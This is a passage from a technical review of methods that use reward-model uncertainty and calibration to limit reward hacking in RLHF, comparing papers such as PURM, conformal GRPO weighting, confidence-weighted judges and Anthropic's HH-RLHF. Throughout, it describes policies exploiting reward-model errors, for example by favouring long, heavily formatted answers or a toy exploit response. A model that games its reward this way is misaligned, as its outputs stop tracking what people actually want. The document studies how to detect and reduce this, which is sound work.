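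With an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the stand-in for the true reward began to fall after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five Bradley–Terry models delayed the fall slightly, while PURM delayed it until about 3,000 steps and reached the highest reward.

The researchers also varied λ. With λ = 0, PURM did only slightly better than the ordinary model, so most of the gain came from the penalty, not from training the reward model differently. With λ = 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. PURM's log loss on RewardBench was only slightly lower than the ordinary model's in all four categories (0.507 against 0.519 on safety, for example), so better win probabilities are unlikely to explain the result.

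Caution may not explain the result either. PURM bases uncertainty on the overlap between score distributions, so a response that scores far above the rest counts as fairly certain. If other responses have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1. One with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.14, so its penalty is much smaller even if its high score is a mistake. In training, the measured uncertainty dropped sharply while the reward was rising fastest. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy had found a good strategy, but the formula would produce the same drop for a policy that had found an exploit.

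The penalty also doesn't distinguish unfamiliar text from contradictory labels. The experiment didn't include an ordinary reward model with a larger KL penalty, which would also have kept the policy closer to familiar text.

A better reward model can reduce reward hacking without any penalty. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built rewards from a small number of active, non-negative factors with uncertain weights. On difficult pairs where the worse response was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Two experts compared the PPO-trained policy with its starting model on 50 prompts, and preferred the trained policy in 51% of judgments and the starting model in 31%. This shows that training helped, but not whether an ordinary reward model would have helped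 as much. The reward model may also have improved because it relied less on length, rather than because it represented uncertainty.

### Giving uncertain responses less weight

GRPO can turn one mistaken score into a large update. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) describes four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long, repetitive one with bold formatting scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one gets +1.66.

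Their remedy has three steps:

1. The reward model predicts several quantiles of each response's reward, and the median serves as its score.
2. Held-out labeled responses determine how wide the interval around a score has to be to contain the true reward at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.
3. In GRPO, responses with wide intervals get less weight.

The second step uses conformal prediction, which guarantees the chosen coverage without assuming a particular distribution. However, it assumes that new responses are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning their order could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. Policy training breaks this assumption because it favors responses with unusually high scores. The intervals could contain 90% of the true rewards on the original data and far fewer on the trained policy's responses.

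The intervals may also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. The paper treats a wide interval as a sign that the reward model is confused, but its theorem about individual responses assumes that the predicted quantiles approach those of the true reward distribution for each response. Under that assumption, the remaining width is aleatoric, because it comes from the spread of the labels. If those labels came from different people, the method would give less weight to responses that people disagree about, even with unlimited data.

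Pan and colleagues report better-calibrated reward models and less reward hacking than with ordinary GRPO on three datasets. Their method changes both the reward model and the weighting, so this comparison can't show which change reduced the hacking.

### Confident judges and disagreeing judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) separated the weighting from the filtering. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, using two AI judges that rated each response from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria. They used the probability each judge assigned to every possible rating, not only the rating it wrote. They then weighted each judge's average rating by 1/(1 + variance). For example, a judge certain of a 4 has a weight of 1, and a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 has an average of 3 and a weight of 0.2. Their combined rating is 3.83, compared with 3.5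 without weights.

They also removed responses on which the judges differed by more than a set share of the scale, usually 30% (1.2 points). They did this by replacing each such response's reward with the group mean, which makes its advantage zero. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

| Judges | Combination | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
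| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence-weighted | 0.330 | 0.364 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Plain average | – | 0.295 |

The best single judge scored 0.339. Confidence weighting alone didn't beat that, but weighting combined with filtering did for both pairs of judges. With filtering, weighting raised the second pair's score from 0.295 to 0.364. That gain may not be due to weighting alone, because the weighted version also uses fractional ratings, while the unweighted version uses whole numbers.

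These differences could partly be chance. Filtering out 5% of responses raised the score on a smaller test set from 0.314 to 0.330, but filtering out 2% lowered it to 0.273 and 9% to 0.301. Such small changes seem unlikely to have opposite effects unless scores vary a lot between training runs. The reported intervals on HealthBench cover variation between test prompts, not between runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the researchers averaged over five runs, and the full method's advantage over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) wasn't statistically significant.

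The experiment is better evidence for filtering than for calibration, because Liu and colleagues didn't check whether the judges' confidence matched how often they were right. They also warn that the filter could remove a response because one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed. Similarly, with human annotators, dropping every disputed response would also drop the ones that only a minority values.

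### Choosing pairs for annotators

Uncertainty can also guide data collection, where the width of the probability bounds matters more than how close the prediction is to 0.5. Suppose both responses in one pair have reward intervals from 1.9 to 2.1, and both in another have intervals from 0.5 to 3.5. The predicted win probability is about 0.5 for each pair, but the bounds are 0.45 to 0.55 for the first and 0.05 to 0.95 for the second. The model should learn more from a new judgment on the second pair.

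This works only if the intervals reflect real errors. The uncertainty estimates from Gleave and Irving's ensemble were only weakly related to its errors, and choosing pairs with probabilities near 0.5 did no better than choosing at random. Choosing pairs with wide intervals can also give annotators strange text that no policy would write. A developer preparing for policy training should therefore favor uncertain pairs that include a high-scoring response.

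When collecting data, a developer may add a bonus for uncertain responses so that people judge more of them. When training the final policy, the developer subtracts a penalty based on the same uncertainty.

### Do probabilities survive optimization?

A reward model calibrated on the original pairs is not guaranteed to stay calibrated after policy training, because the KL-penalized optimum multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes evaluating the trained policy as a prediction problem with exponential weights, in which errors on high-scoring responses count the most.

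Suppose a starting model writes ordinary responses 99% of the time and an exploit the other 1%. The reward model gives every ordinary response a reward of 0 and the exploit a reward of 5, but people like them equally. The optimal policy writes the exploit 60% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.5.

| Pairs that people judge | ECE at β = 1 | ECE at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses from the starting model | 0.01 | 0.01 |
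| Two responses from the trained policy | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| One response from each | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The reward model looks almost perfectly calibrated before training because few of the original pairs contain the exploit. At β = 0.5, it also looks calibrated on the trained policy's own responses, since nearly all of them are exploits and the reward model correctly predicts a tie between two exploits. Only comparisons between the trained policy's responses and the starting model's show how wrong the predicted improvement is, so a developer who collects fresh judgments should include those comparisons.

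*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early test for this problem that needs no new judgments. Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored the responses with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers call the test inconclusive because the two models may share errors. A growing gap is a warning, but the lack of one doesn't show that the scores are right. The evaluation of PURM has the same weakness.

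They also compared the policy's scores with the range of scores in the human comparisons. In an earlier version of the project, helpfulness scores stayed within that range, but harmlessness scores reached its upper tail. Policies from that period often gave exaggerated answers to mildly sensitive questions, such as telling users to seek professional help. This check takes little effort and shows when a policy's scores have moved outside the range where anyone has checked the calibration.

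In the same project, the final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the earliest language models, 70% of pairs from models that had picked their best response from several candidates, and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. These figures are for one reward model on three test sets, so they don't show a model getting worse during training. Better responses are harder to tell apart, and the reward model could still be calibrated if its average confidence also fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Crowdworkers' preferences between policies are stronger evidence of a problem, because they didn't match the rates that the reward scores predicted. The researchers attribute a significant part of that mismatch to distribution shift.

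### Training on fresh comparisons

The Anthropic researchers addressed this by collecting comparisons of the newest policies' responses about once a week, adding them to the old data, and training new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, the researchers trained one reward model on about 44,000 of the original comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They used the same settings for both and trained a policy against each. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. The researchers expected fresh data to improve calibration at high scores, but this experiment measured the quality of the policies, so more accurate rankings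 of good responses could equally well explain the result.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a similar approach for a model that predicts the measured gain from a proposal. It expresses the true average gain as the predicted average plus the prediction bias under the current policy. In the exploit example at β = 1, the predicted average reward is 3 and the true average is 0, so the bias is −3. Between segments of training, the method tests some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and gives the predictor the real outcomes. Testing these makes sense because the policy is learning to favor them.

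### Calibration measured during training

Few researchers have measured calibration while a policy was training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did so with mathematics problems, using an answer key to check every response. Their reward is the probability that an answer is correct, so the results are about correctness, not human preference. They compared their company's own model with an ordinary AI judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. They fitted Platt scaling to each on 1,024 answers written by other models, then kept the scaling fixed while training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

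| | Company's model | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on the answers used for fitting | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| ECE on the policy's answers during training | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Policy's accuracy after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The two rewards were almost equally well calibrated on the original answers, but one had nearly twice the calibration error of the other on the policy's answers. Checking calibration before training would have missed most of this difference.

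The company's model gave average probabilities 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, with no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it. But the run covered only 25,600 answers, about a sixth of the number at which Anthropic's two reward models began to disagree, so the policy might have learned to exploit the model in a longer run.

The better-calibrated reward didn't clearly produce a better policy. The difference was 1.3 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1, p = 0.16), based on one training run with each reward. Even a clear difference wouldn't have isolated the effect of calibration, because the company's model also ranked answers better. When only one of a group's eight answers was correct, it ranked that answer first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge. In 57% of all groups, the answers were either all right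 or all wrong, which left little for the policy to learn from either reward.

Calibration was worse on harder problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the company's model gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Its ECE was 0.11. Agnihotri and Kapoor had fitted the correction to answers to problems of mixed difficulty, and they propose refitting it on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems.
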